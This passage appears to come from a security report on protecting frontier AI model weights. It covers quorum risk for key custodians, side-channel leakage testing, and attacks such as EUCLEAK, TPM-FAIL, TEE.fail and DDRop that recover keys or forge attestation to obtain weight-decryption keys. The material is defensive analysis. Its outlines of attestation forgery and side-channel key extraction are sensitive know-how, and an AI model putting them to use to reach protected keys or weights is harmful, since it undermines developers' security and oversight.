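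Regularly issuing new shares of the same secret, using a new random polynomial each time, reduces the risk from stolen shares because an old share cannot be combined with a new one. With yearly replacement, an attacker must steal two shares in the same year, and the five-year risk falls from 8.3 to 2.1 percent. Replacement does not protect against a custodian who is still cooperating with the attacker, because that custodian also receives a new share.

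### Failures that affect everyone at once

The calculation so far assumes that an attacker must compromise each custodian separately. One administrator of the approval system may be able to bypass all of them, as may one malicious software update. One deceptive request may also persuade every approver who sees it. If such common causes have a combined probability c and are independent of the individual compromises, the total risk is

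c + (1 − c) × P(k, n)

The table uses an illustrative c of 0.5 percent a year.

| Rule | Separate compromises only | With common causes |
|---|---|---|
| One of 10 | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| Two of 10 | 0.43% | 0.92% |
| Three of 10 | 0.011% | 0.51% |
| Two of 20 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Three of 20 | 0.10% | 0.60% |

Common causes account for more than half of the risk under the two-of-ten rule and nearly all of it under the three-of-ten rule. A third approver still helps, but the total risk can't fall below 0.5 percent even if all ten custodians must approve. Reducing it further requires changing the approval system itself, for example by having different people administer different parts of it. If machines hold the shares, NIST suggests varying their operating systems, vendors and locations, since one flaw could otherwise compromise all of them.

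The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on February 21, 2025 shows how a common cause can defeat a quorum. Bybit kept the funds in a wallet that required signatures from three of six people, according to Cyfrin's *Case Study Bybit Hack*. If each signer had an independent 1 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance of three corrupt signers would be about 0.002 percent. The attackers got the signatures without corrupting any signer. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that they compromised a computer belonging to a developer of the wallet software and altered the web page that Bybit's signers used. The page displayed a routine transfer while sending the signers' devices a request to hand over control of the wallet. The signers approved the request, and Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion.

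The signers' hardware devices could have offered an independent check. Cyfrin reports that the last signer checked the web address and the destination on the page but admitted that he "didn't check fully" the details on his device. Those details were also hard to interpret. Rivas and colleagues point out that the altered request differed from a normal one mainly in unreadable data and a code for a type of operation that Bybit had legitimately used before. They suggest devices that display requests in readable form, a wallet limited to the few operations Bybit needed, and a separate service that checks each request against fixed rules.

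Custodians who approve the release of a weight-decryption key could face the same problem. A request might identify the destination server by a long string of digits that represents its software, and no one can check that string by eye. If all the custodians rely on one web page to translate it, an attacker who controls the page could trick them into approving the wrong server.

Coercion and recruitment can also affect several custodians without affecting all of them. Suppose that in one year out of 20 an intelligence service targets the group and has a 10 percent chance of compromising each custodian, and that the chance in other years is 0.5 percent. The average is still just under 1 percent, but the yearly risk under a two-of-ten rule rises from 0.43 to 1.4 percent. Under a three-of-ten rule it rises from 0.011 to 0.35 percent, about 30 times as high. The average q therefore isn't enough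 to calculate the risk, even if somebody could measure it.

### One corrupt custodian and an honest colleague

A single corrupt custodian may also obtain the second approval from a colleague, by recruiting them, threatening them or relying on them not to look closely. If the chance of this is r, the yearly risk under the two-of-ten rule, leaving out common causes, is

0.43% + 9.1% × r

If r is 10 percent, the risk is 1.3 percent. This extra term stays below 0.43 percent only if colleagues refuse more than 95 percent of bad requests.

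The corrupt custodian may be able to ask several colleagues. If each of nine colleagues independently refuses 95 percent of bad requests, and a refusal has no consequences, a custodian who asks all nine has a 37 percent chance that at least one will agree. A refused request should therefore trigger an investigation, or at least prevent the requester from asking someone else, just as a PIN system limits wrong guesses.

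Hospitals provide some evidence on how well second checkers perform, because many require two nurses to check high-risk drugs before giving them to a patient. A classic comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with one checker and 2.12 with two, a 29 percent reduction that the researchers doubted was clinically important. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a similar 30 percent reduction in the risk of omitted doses with double-checking.

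The wider evidence on double-checking is limited. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) reports that a 2019 review by Koyama and colleagues found only thirteen studies, few of them randomized. The antimicrobial study cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. Most comparisons in that review didn't define or investigate how closely staff followed the procedure for independent checks.

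Staff often don't carry out the full check. In the simulation *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants performed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check. Forty-eight percent checked the dose, and fewer than 30 percent performed each of the other items. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary among the reasons for skipping it. The review also notes that a signed record doesn't prove that the second nurse checked independently, since the first may have told them what to expect. An approval log likewise doesn't prove that each approver checked the request independently.

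If key custodians caught only 29 percent of bad requests, r would be 71 percent and the yearly risk under the two-of-ten rule would be 6.9 percent, not far below the 9.6 percent for a single approver. But we can't take r from the hospital figures, because nurses look for accidental mistakes, whereas a corrupt custodian can design a request to look normal, which probably makes it harder to catch. On the other hand, key releases may be rare enough for approvers to spend an hour on each request. Approvers will tend to treat requests as routine if they arrive many times a day, so a developer could let software approve ordinary server restarts under fixed rules and have people review only the exceptions. The software and its rules would then become another common cause.

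### Emergency access

A k-of-n rule can also lock out the key's owner, because any n − k + 1 custodians can block a release by refusing to use their shares or losing them. Shamir suggested balancing this risk against theft by setting n = 2k − 1. With three of five, for example, the owner can lose two shares and still recover the key, while an attacker with two shares learns nothing about it.

If one person can use emergency ("break glass") access alone, the quorum no longer limits the risk. An emergency account with a 1 percent yearly chance of compromise raises the total risk under the two-of-ten rule from 0.43 to 1.4 percent, not counting common causes of compromise. Giving senior staff extra shares has a similar effect. In one of Shamir's examples, any three executives can sign a cheque, but the president holds three shares and can sign alone. A 1 percent chance that the president is compromised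 is almost 90 times the chance of a corrupt quorum under a three-of-ten rule. An emergency route weakens the system less if it also needs a quorum, perhaps of people outside the normal group, and alerts everyone when someone uses it.

### Base rates of insider compromise

All these calculations need a value for q, and the available statistics don't provide one. BetaNews' *One in 50 employees could be a malicious insider* (2016) reports research by the security company Imperva, in which 36 percent of surveyed companies had suffered an incident involving malicious insiders in the past year. The one-in-50 figure is the share of employees whom Imperva considered malicious, not the share who become compromised each year, and a survey of companies is a poor way to count individuals. Using that figure as q would give a 1.6 percent risk under the two-of-ten rule.

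More recent figures have a similar problem. Mimecast's *Insider Risk Management & Data Protection*, from another security company, gives an average of six insider incidents per organization per month in 2026. That is 72 a year, or 7.2 per 100 employees at a company of 1,000 people but 0.07 per 100 at a company of 100,000. One employee can also cause several incidents.

Academic work is more careful but doesn't measure q either. *Insider threats among Dutch SMEs* (2023) surveyed 496 entrepreneurs and managers at small and medium-sized firms about malicious, negligent and well-meaning insiders. Incidents were relatively uncommon, and a few firms reported a disproportionate number of them, which is a reason to doubt that one average applies everywhere. A study by CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, analysed 49 insider attacks between 1996 and 2002. Schneier observed in *Insider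 Threats* that it covered the details of the attacks and not how common they were.

Even a reliable rate for ordinary employees might not apply to custodians of frontier model weights. Developers can choose and vet custodians carefully, which should lower q, but a foreign intelligence service has far more reason to target them than to target typical office workers. Uncertainty about q has a large effect on the two-person risk, which grows roughly with the square of q when q is small. Under a two-of-ten rule with independent custodians, raising q from 0.1 percent to 10 percent raises the yearly risk from 0.0045 percent to 26 percent.

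## Laboratory measurement of side-channel leakage

Calculations like Entrust's assume that an attacker learns only whether each guess was right. But the time a device takes to use a key, the power it draws and the electromagnetic radiation it emits can all vary with the key's value. An attacker who measures them may be able to work out the key in small pieces, in which case the key's length no longer limits the chance of success. Laboratories assess a device's resistance either by attacking it and counting the successes or by running statistical tests for leakage. Both methods give precise numbers, but only for the attacks or leaks that the laboratory looked for.

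### Recovering a key one byte at a time

A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3 × 10³⁸, but a chip running the AES cipher starts by handling the key's 16 bytes separately. It combines each key byte with one byte of the input and looks up the result in a table. The chip's power consumption during each lookup depends slightly on the table's output, and therefore on only one of the 16 key bytes.

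To recover a key from power consumption, an attacker records a power trace during each of many encryptions with known inputs. One key byte has 256 possible values, and for each value the attacker can calculate what the cipher's lookup table would have output in every trace. The attacker then sorts the traces by one bit of that output and compares the average power of the two groups. If the assumed value is right, the averages differ because the chip handled a 0 in one group and a 1 in the other. If it is wrong, the sorting is close to random and the averages are nearly equal.

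Attacking a 128-bit key one byte at a time requires testing 16 × 256 = 4,096 hypotheses instead of 2¹²⁸. A 256-bit key only doubles the number, to 8,192.

The most demanding part of the attack is therefore collecting the measurements. Each trace contains far more noise than signal, and averaging reduces the noise only by the square root of the number of traces, so a signal half as strong requires four times as many. In *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, Whitnall and Oswald attacked AES on two small processors with 10,000 traces each and on a radio-tag chip with 5,000. On all three devices, they found points in the traces that reliably revealed part of the key.

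An electromagnetic probe close to the chip picks up much the same information as a power measurement. Timing attacks need less equipment because the attacker only has to measure how long the device takes to respond, and they sometimes work over a network.

Entrust's figure of 2⁻¹²⁸ per attempt is still correct for an attacker who only guesses. If the device that holds the operator's key leaks information about it, the figure doesn't apply, and a replacement can't be calculated from the key's length.

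### Counting successful attacks

The most direct way to measure resistance is to repeat an attack many times with a fixed number of traces. The success rate is the share of runs that recover the key. Guessing entropy is the average rank of the correct value when the attack orders all candidates from most to least likely. For a single byte, a guessing entropy of 1 means the attack always ranks the correct value first, and 128.5 means it does no better than random guessing. Evaluators plot both measures against the number of traces.

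An attack can succeed without ranking the correct value of each key byte first. If the correct value of all 16 bytes is among the top four candidates, the attacker has 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, keys left to try, which takes a few seconds at a billion keys a second. But a high success rate for single bytes can make an attack look more dangerous than it is. An attack that finds each byte 90 percent of the time gets all 16 right in only 19 percent of runs, if the errors are independent and the attacker doesn't try lower-ranked candidates.

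A success rate has the right form for a bound because it gives the probability that an attack succeeds with a stated number of measurements. But establishing a low rate takes many runs. If 100 independent runs all fail, the true success rate is below 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. The old FIPS 140-2 standard limited the chance of guessing correctly within a minute to one in 100,000. Showing that an attack's success rate is below that limit, with the same confidence, would take about 300,000 runs without a success.

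The result also applies only to the attack that the laboratory used. *The Price of Peeking* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) points to new research that bounds the success rate of a fixed set of attackers with a stated confidence, but somebody may still invent a better attack. Whitnall and Oswald argue that testing every known attack is becoming unsustainable, because the number of attacks keeps growing and evaluators can't easily predict which will work best on a given chip.

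### Testing for leakage without an attack

Leakage detection avoids the choice of attack by testing whether the measurements depend on the data at all. In a fixed-versus-random test, the evaluator records one group of traces while the device processes the same input every time, and another while it processes random inputs. The key is the same throughout. For each moment in the recording, the evaluator then compares the two groups using Welch's t-test:

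t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the average measurements in the two groups, s₁² and s₂² are their variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of traces. By convention, a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. *Rosita++* (2021) explains that this threshold gives about a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm at a single moment, if there are more than 1,000 traces and the two groups are similar in size and variance. The method, known as test vector leakage assessment, dates from 2011 and still dominates practice, according to Feretzakis and Papaspyridis.

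Whether a device passes depends heavily on the number of traces. Suppose that at one moment the averages differ by 0.04 standard deviations, roughly the smallest difference that Whitnall and Oswald managed to exploit. With 5,000 traces in each group, the expected value of t is

0.04 × √(5,000/2) = 2.0

and the device will almost certainly pass. With 50,000 in each group, the expected value is 6.3 and it will almost certainly fail. The chip is equally vulnerable in both cases.

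Evaluators can also distort the result by checking it while they are still collecting traces, since each check is another chance of a false alarm. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested this on electromagnetic recordings with randomly assigned labels, so there was no real leak to find. Repeated checks against the 4.5 threshold gave a false alarm in 2.7 to 12.9 percent of trials, compared with 0 to 4.7 percent for a single check at the end. They propose a test that stays valid however often the evaluator checks, but it needed around 1.7 to 2.4 times as many traces to find a weak leak. Missed leaks are a greater risk than false alarms for the owner of a weight-decryption key, since false alarms mainly hurt the manufacturer.

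### ISO/IEC 17825 and its critics

ISO/IEC 17825 uses these methods in a pass-or-fail test for modules intended to meet FIPS Level 3 or 4, although a FIPS certificate alone doesn't show that a laboratory ran the test. The first three rows below give limits from the 2016 edition. The last two give Whitnall and Oswald's calculation of the chance that one test detects a leak at a single moment, with leak size in standard deviations.

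| | FIPS Level 3 | FIPS Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of traces | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Maximum recording time per test | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum recording time overall | 72 hours | 288 hours |
| Chance of detecting a leak of 0.04 | 52% | Nearly 100% |
| Chance of detecting a leak of 0.001 | 2.8% | 3.6% |

Whitnall and Oswald's main criticism is that the 2016 edition could fail secure devices and pass vulnerable ones. It accepted a 5 percent risk of a false alarm at each moment in a recording, far more than the 0.001 percent that a threshold of 4.5 implies. Evaluators had to confirm any leak with a second set of recordings. Even with this check, Whitnall and Oswald calculate that a secure device has a more than even chance of failing once a recording has 600 moments, and a recording can have many thousands. They conclude that the standard would fail practically every device if applied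 to the letter.

The risk of missing a leak depends on its size. An unprotected chip usually leaks at many moments, so a test has many chances to find a leak. In one example based on a real processor, with about 30 leaks of size 0.04, a test using only 10,000 traces had a 93 percent chance of revealing and confirming at least one. But reported attacks on protected hardware have succeeded using up to 500 million traces, which implies that attackers can exploit far smaller leaks. Detecting a leak of size 0.001 at a single moment with 95 percent reliability would take almost 52 million traces, over 500 times the number for FIPS Level 4.

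They recommend larger samples, a stricter threshold and a standard statistical correction for testing many moments at once. They also want evaluators to publish the error rates and the smallest leak the test could have detected. A buyer could then at least tell which leaks a passing result makes unlikely.

In January 2024, ISO/IEC replaced the first edition with a second, *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules*, which has updated test methods and a new introduction about the level of security to expect. According to the introduction, the method can provide low to medium assurance but not high assurance, because evaluators treat the module as a closed box. Even after a module passes, attackers with more resources can succeed with the same types of attack, and more sophisticated attacks may also work. ISO/IEC thus largely accepts the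 critics' view of what a pass means. It also states that assurance hardly increases beyond a certain number of traces, which is difficult to reconcile with Whitnall and Oswald's figures for tiny leaks. The difference may reflect the standard's purpose, which is to provide a repeatable test at moderate cost.

Passing the test doesn't set an upper limit on leakage, even with a larger sample. *Rosita++* notes that a negative result covers only the fixed inputs and the number of traces that the evaluator used. AES with a 128-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ combinations of key and input, and some may leak more than others. *Rosita* (2019), an earlier paper on the same kind of tool, points out that the usual test examines each moment separately, so it misses leaks that appear only when an attacker combines measurements from several moments.

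The t-test also compares only averages. Two groups of measurements can have the same average but differently shaped distributions, and an attacker can exploit the difference. *Beyond TVLA* (2026) compares the t-test with the Anderson-Darling test, which compares whole distributions, on a device running a neural network. With 25,000 traces per group, the t-test generally stayed close to its threshold, while the Anderson-Darling test found leaks at three moments that the t-test had missed.

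Passing a leakage test with a given number of traces doesn't show that an attack would need at least that many. Whitnall and Oswald expect attacks to need fewer traces than detection, because an attacker looks for one particular weakness with a method designed for it. An attack that uses 20,000 traces could therefore succeed against a module that passes with 100,000. Failing the test doesn't prove much about attacks either, since some detectable leaks reveal nothing useful about the key.

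### Masking

The main defence against power and electromagnetic attacks is masking, which splits every sensitive value inside the chip into random shares that are all needed to recover it. A secret bit b becomes two shares, a random bit m and the bit b XOR m, which is 0 if b and m match and 1 if they differ. The shares are 00 or 11 with equal probability if b is 0, and 01 or 10 with equal probability if b is 1. Each share on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever b is, so the average power the chip draws while handling that share does not depend on b.

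An attacker can still combine the measurements from two moments, because the shares match only when b is 0. Doing so multiplies the noise of the measurements. In a simple model, if an attack on the unmasked chip needs 100 traces, an attack on two shares needs about 100², or 10,000, and one on three shares needs about a million. Masking can therefore support a mathematical argument that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with the number of shares.

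Security proofs for masking typically assume that the attacker sees only a limited number of internal values, or sees all of them through enough noise. They also assume that the shares leak independently and that the chip generates fresh, uniform random numbers. If the noise is low, an attacker can read each share almost directly, and extra shares add little protection.

Hardware can easily violate the independence assumption. Suppose a chip stores one share of a secret bit in a register and then overwrites it with the other share. The power the chip draws depends on whether the stored value changes, which happens only if the secret bit is 1. The attacker can then recover the secret from the power draw at a single moment, even though the proof for the algorithm is correct.

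Developers therefore must also measure masked devices. *Efficient and Implementation-Hardened RBLWE on Commodity Cortex-M Microcontrollers* (2026) describes a masked version of an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers. In tests that added 5,000 traces at a time, the unmasked multiplication crossed the 4.5 threshold, while the masked one reached only 3.57. The full masked decryption reached 4.36, which the paper attributes to unprotected steps around the masked core.

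The device passes because 4.36 is below the threshold of 4.5, but that value could come from a real leak or noise. If the leak is real, about 7 percent more traces would push the expected value past 4.5. But in a recording with 10,000 independent moments and no leak, at least one value of t exceeds 4 in nearly half of tests. This kind of first-order test also examines only one moment at a time, so passing it is little evidence that the device resists an attacker who combines shares. The 2024 edition of ISO/IEC 17825 has the same gap because it focuses on first-order attacks and doesn't account for a module's masking.

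### EUCLEAK

A flaw called EUCLEAK shows that a certified chip can be much less resistant to attack than its certification suggests. It affected chips made by Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers of secure elements, the small protected chips that hold keys in bank cards, passports and security keys. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) demonstrated the flaw by extracting a private key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a token used to log in to accounts.

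The token signs login challenges with ECDSA, a common signature scheme. For each signature the chip picks a secret random number k, used only once, and calculates

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod M

where d is the private key, h is a hash of the message, M is a public constant, and r is a number that the chip derives from k. The signature consists of r and s. Anyone who learns k can rearrange the equation to get the private key:

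d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod M

In a toy example, M = 17, d = 5, h = 2, k = 3 and r = 7. The inverse of 3 is 6, because 3 × 6 = 18, which is 1 modulo 17. So s = 6 × (2 + 35) = 222, which is also 1 modulo 17. An attacker who knows k calculates ks − h = 1 and multiplies it by 5, the inverse of 7, to get the private key, d = 5.

The leak came from the calculation of k⁻¹. Infineon's software used a version of Euclid's algorithm in which the duration of each step depended on the numbers involved, and an electromagnetic probe could detect the differences. Infineon had masked k by multiplying it by a random number, but the mask was only 32 bits long. Once Roche had recovered the masked value, he had at most about four billion masks to try, and a faster method needs only tens of thousands of steps. Each successful attack took fewer than 2²⁸ runs of a short calculation, whereas the best general attack on a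 key of this type takes about 2¹²⁸ operations.

The attacker needs physical access to the token and must open its case and place a probe above the chip. Roche's equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. The oscilloscope used for the YubiKey added about €30,000, but Roche was confident that a cheaper one would have been enough. Recording 200 signatures took about five minutes, and Roche estimates that an attacker could return the token in less than an hour if they had a reliable way to open and reseal it. The analysis took about 24 hours, most of it by hand, and could take under an hour with better software. Five of the six recordings that Roche selected for analysis yielded the key, an average of one success per 40 signatures.

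These figures exclude the research, which took two years, including long pauses. Roche first studied the leak on a smartcard that had a similar chip and allowed the user to choose the private key. An attacker who repeats the work now could skip much of this research.

Between 2010 and 2024, the vulnerable software went through about 80 evaluations under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, and none found the flaw. All were at the top two of the scheme's five levels of vulnerability testing. If each evaluation had independently had even a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been about 0.02 percent. Either each evaluation's chance of finding it was much lower than 10 percent, or the evaluations weren't independent. Roche found that a single laboratory had carried out all of them, so a lack of independence is at least part of the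 explanation.

Roche reported the flaw to Infineon and Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, in April 2024. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's software with its own, and it released the new version in May. Users can't update a YubiKey's firmware, so older keys remain vulnerable. By July Infineon had a patch that makes the mask as long as k, but the patched software hadn't yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation when Roche published in September. Roche suspected that the flaw extended to all of Infineon's security chips, which Infineon neither confirmed nor denied. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), a public vulnerability record, also lists Yubico's YubiHSM 2 hardware security module as vulnerable if its firmware is older than 2.4.0.

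ECDSA keys sign messages and don't decrypt data, so EUCLEAK doesn't directly expose a key-encryption key. It can expose the key an operator uses to authenticate to the device that holds the key-encryption key. An attacker who clones the token avoids the PIN check that a thief would face, and the owner may never notice that the token was missing. The attacker still has to make the token produce signatures during the recording, so Roche recommends requiring a PIN or fingerprint for access. Roche also points out that some services can detect clones by counting signatures, and considers an affected token safer than no token because phishing is the more common threat.

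### A remote timing attack on a certified module

EUCLEAK requires an hour of uninterrupted physical access to the device, but some timing leaks are large enough to measure remotely. In 2019 researchers disclosed TPM-FAIL, a set of flaws in trusted platform modules (TPMs), which store a computer's keys and can sign statements about the software it runs. As with EUCLEAK, the time taken to calculate an ECDSA signature depended on a secret number. The researchers recovered the private key of a server for encrypted connections by timing 45,000 connection attempts over a network (The Hacker News, 2019). With access to the machine itself, the attack took 4 to 20 minutes.

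Nexus Decode's *TPM–Fail* (2019), which reproduces answers by the researchers, reports that the server used an Intel firmware TPM with FIPS 140-2 certification. The researchers found a similar leak in an STMicroelectronics chip that had passed a Common Criteria evaluation that was supposed to cover this kind of attack.

Manufacturers can often fix timing leaks in software by making the calculation take the same time for every secret value. STMicroelectronics' *Information on ECDSA signature generation* announces certified firmware updates for the affected chips. Nuvoton's *SA-002* describes a timing leak in a Nuvoton TPM. Nuvoton classed the leak as a physical attack and also fixed it in firmware.

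### Rate limits and key rotation

Recording the N measurements that an attack needs takes N/r seconds on a device that performs r operations a second. A developer who can't measure or remove a leak may still be able to limit r. The table applies three rates to the attacks above. The fastest is 2²⁰ operations a minute, which is the speed Entrust gives for commands to its module. Many devices are far slower.

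| Attack | Measurements | 1,000 a day | One a second | 2²⁰ a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUCLEAK, per success | 40 | 58 minutes | 40 seconds | Under 0.01 seconds |
| TPM-FAIL, over a network | 45,000 | 45 days | 12.5 hours | 2.6 seconds |
| Largest cited attack on masked hardware | 500 million | 1,370 years | 16 years | 8 hours |

Rate limits work best alongside masking, which raises the number of traces an attack needs. A limit of one operation per second makes an attack that needs 500 million traces impractical, but EUCLEAK needs far fewer, and a limit strict enough to stop it would make a login token almost unusable. A key-encryption key is easier to protect with a rate limit because the key management system uses it mainly when a server loads a model. A developer with 1,000 server starts a day could cap decryptions at slightly more than 1,000 a day. The device itself has to enforce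 the cap, since an attacker with physical access may be able to send it requests directly.

Replacing the key regularly limits N. If a server changes its key after 10,000 connections, an attacker can't collect 45,000 measurements of the same key. However, fewer measurements may still have a small chance of revealing the key, and the attacker can try again with each new one. If 10,000 measurements had a 0.1 percent chance of revealing a key, an attacker who took that many of each weekly key for a year would have up to a 5.2 percent chance of recovering at least one of the 52 keys.

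An attacker may need only one old key to decrypt model weights. Suppose the attacker has copied the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key. If the developer then replaces only the key-encryption key, the old one still unwraps the copied data key. Generating a new data key and re-encrypting the weights protects the new files but not the ones the attacker already has.

Neither measure limits how much an attacker can practice on other devices. Roche learned to recognize the leak on a smartcard and then used that knowledge on the YubiKey, which is partly why so few signatures were enough. An attacker who buys the same model of module can measure it as often as they like, at full speed and with keys they choose, before they touch the module that protects the weights.

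## Attack experiments on key-storage modules and confidential computing

A server obtains a weight-decryption key from the key service by presenting a signed attestation statement instead of a PIN or password. An attacker who can forge that statement gets the key on the first request, so a limit on failed attempts doesn't stop the attack. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers forged such statements, or extracted the secrets used to sign them, on both Intel and AMD server processors. The equipment for the physical attacks cost between €50 and $1,000.

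The attacks on processors target the features used for confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory and isolated from the machine's administrator. The isolated area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. Running a model inside a TEE is called confidential inference.

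### Conditions for a safe key release

The key service can only check signatures and compare measurements with a list of approved values, because it can't inspect the server itself. The measurements are hashes of the boot software, the operating system and the program that loads the model.

A server with AI accelerators has to supply evidence from both the accelerators and the host processor. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes the process for its Blackwell chips. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each chip during manufacture. An NVIDIA verification service checks the accelerator's signed report together with measurements from the host's Intel or AMD processor. If everything matches, the model's owner can send the decryption key into a protected virtual machine on the host. This process normally runs once, at startup. The check also relies on other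 NVIDIA services that list known-good firmware and revoked certificates. In NVIDIA's tests, the protected system ran at up to 98 percent of its usual speed.

Every stage of the release depends on conditions that the key service can't fully verify. Most of the conditions in the table come from the risks that Pattern Labs and Anthropic list.

| Stage | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Building the loading program | The compiled program matches the source code that the developer reviewed |
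| Measuring the server | The hardware measures the software that really runs, with debugging switched off |
| Signing the statement | Nobody else has the signing key of the processor or accelerator |
| Checking the statement | The key service validates signatures correctly and approves no software with known flaws |
| Sending the key | Only the attested environment can decrypt the reply |
| Using the key | The processor and accelerator keep everyone else out of the protected memory |

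Attestation can identify a program but can't show that the program is harmless. If an attacker has tampered with the developer's build server, a malicious program built there will still produce a valid attestation statement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that several parties compile the same source code and compare the results. They also warn that if a developer finds a flaw in an old version of the loading program but leaves that version on the approved list, an attacker can run it, pass the check and exploit the flaw.

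The connection between the server and the key service can be a weak point too. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attacks that divert a connection, so that the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented these attacks. The affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

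Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design partly protects against this, because the signed statement includes the server's fresh public key. An attacker who merely relays messages should get a reply that only the genuine server can decrypt, but one who can forge the whole statement can put their own public key in it.

Anthropic tries to reduce the amount of software that has to be trustworthy. In the design it was developing in 2025, only a small loader, running in its own virtual machine, handles decrypted weights. The loader accepts only programs signed by a build server that checks whether several engineers have reviewed the code. The rest of the inference software can change frequently without affecting the protection. The design helps with the first and last conditions in the table, but it doesn't protect against a stolen signing key.

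### Attacks on the memory bus

Confidential computing encrypts data before it leaves the processor for the memory modules. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers covered up to 512 megabytes of memory and gave stronger guarantees. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) write in *Poster*, a summary of their TEE.fail experiments, that Intel gave up some of these guarantees to cover as much as a terabyte on servers. The server version doesn't protect against an attacker who replaces current data with old data. Its encryption is also deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result.

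Deterministic encryption lets an observer recognize repeated values without decrypting them. For example, a signing program may use every few bits of its secret key to choose an entry from a table. An observer who has learned what the encrypted entries look like can follow the lookups and reconstruct the key. A longer key offers little protection, as with power measurements of a leaking chip.

To observe or alter the traffic, researchers put an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and the motherboard.

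| Experiment | Memory and targets | Equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | DDR4; Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Recovered a key used for SGX attestation |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | DDR4; Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Under €50 | Read and altered SGX-protected memory; also broke AMD's protection |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5; Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Recovered an Intel attestation key, and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |
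| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5; Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $200 | Took control of TDX virtual machines and forged their attestation |

WireTap is a passive attack, while Battering RAM actively redirects memory accesses so that an attacker can reach protected data through a different address. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* explains that WireTap's builders used second-hand electronics to break attestation, the mechanism that lets an SGX program prove its identity. The Hacker News (2025) quotes a comparison in which WireTap mainly breaches confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly breaches integrity. Intel says that either attack can expose attestation keys.

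TEE.fail extended the listening attack to the newer DDR5 memory. Chuang and colleagues attacked a server and recovered a key that Intel had certified for signing other attestation keys. With it, they could sign attestations for any software they chose. Intel's system rated the server fully up to date, so keeping up with Intel's patches would not have protected its owner.

AMD's latest processors can hide encrypted memory from the software that manages virtual machines, which defends against earlier attacks of this kind, but the feature doesn't hide memory from a probe on the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from cryptographic code running inside a protected AMD virtual machine, even though the code was designed to resist timing attacks.

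Protecting the attestation key alone is not enough. In another test, Chuang and colleagues left that key untouched and took a blockchain program's own private key directly from its TEE. They then used it to obtain a master key shared by all the network's validators. The same approach might not work on the key that decrypts a weight file, because the attack depends on how a program uses its key. The published targets were mostly blockchain systems, plus a notebook server and a language model interface, and did not include a frontier developer's key service.

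*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), from a different group that includes several of the Battering RAM researchers, describes an interposer that discards selected writes to memory. The processor later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly, and cannot detect that it is out of date. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to forge attestation reports and to put a protected virtual machine into debug mode, which a key service would normally refuse to accept. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* gives the cost and reports that the effect on AMD was more limited.

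Older estimates of what such attacks cost are now too high. Earlier work put a memory-interposition setup at around $170,000, at least 170 times what Chuang and colleagues spent. By 2025, a security assessment would have been wrong to assume that only well-funded laboratories could afford the attack.

The attacks also need little time on site, although accounts differ. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer of blockchain systems, gives less than 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 for TEE.fail. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes three minutes for TEE.fail. The figures may cover different parts of the work. DDRop's board takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's normal speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

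### Borrowed GPU attestations

Chuang and colleagues also got past NVIDIA's attestation without extracting a signing key from any NVIDIA chip. They forged the host processor's half of the evidence and presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer. Two applications then accepted a machine that was running workloads without any TEE protection.

A similar attack on a key service might not require physical access to the developer's data centre. If the service accepts any genuine Intel processor that appears to run the approved loading program, an attacker could buy a compatible server, extract its attestation key in a private workshop and forge an attestation containing their own public key. The service would then encrypt the data key for the attacker. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, points out that an attestation looks the same whether the machine is in a large cloud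 provider's data centre or a garage. Guards and cameras at the data centre therefore could not interfere with the extraction, though the attacker would still need a network route to the key service and copies of the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key.

For the bound, this is a much worse failure than a weak PIN, because the attacker makes no failed attempts, the request looks ordinary, and the signing key can come from any compatible processor on the market. The developer can avoid this by accepting only processors it has listed in advance, which forces the attacker to compromise one of those machines.

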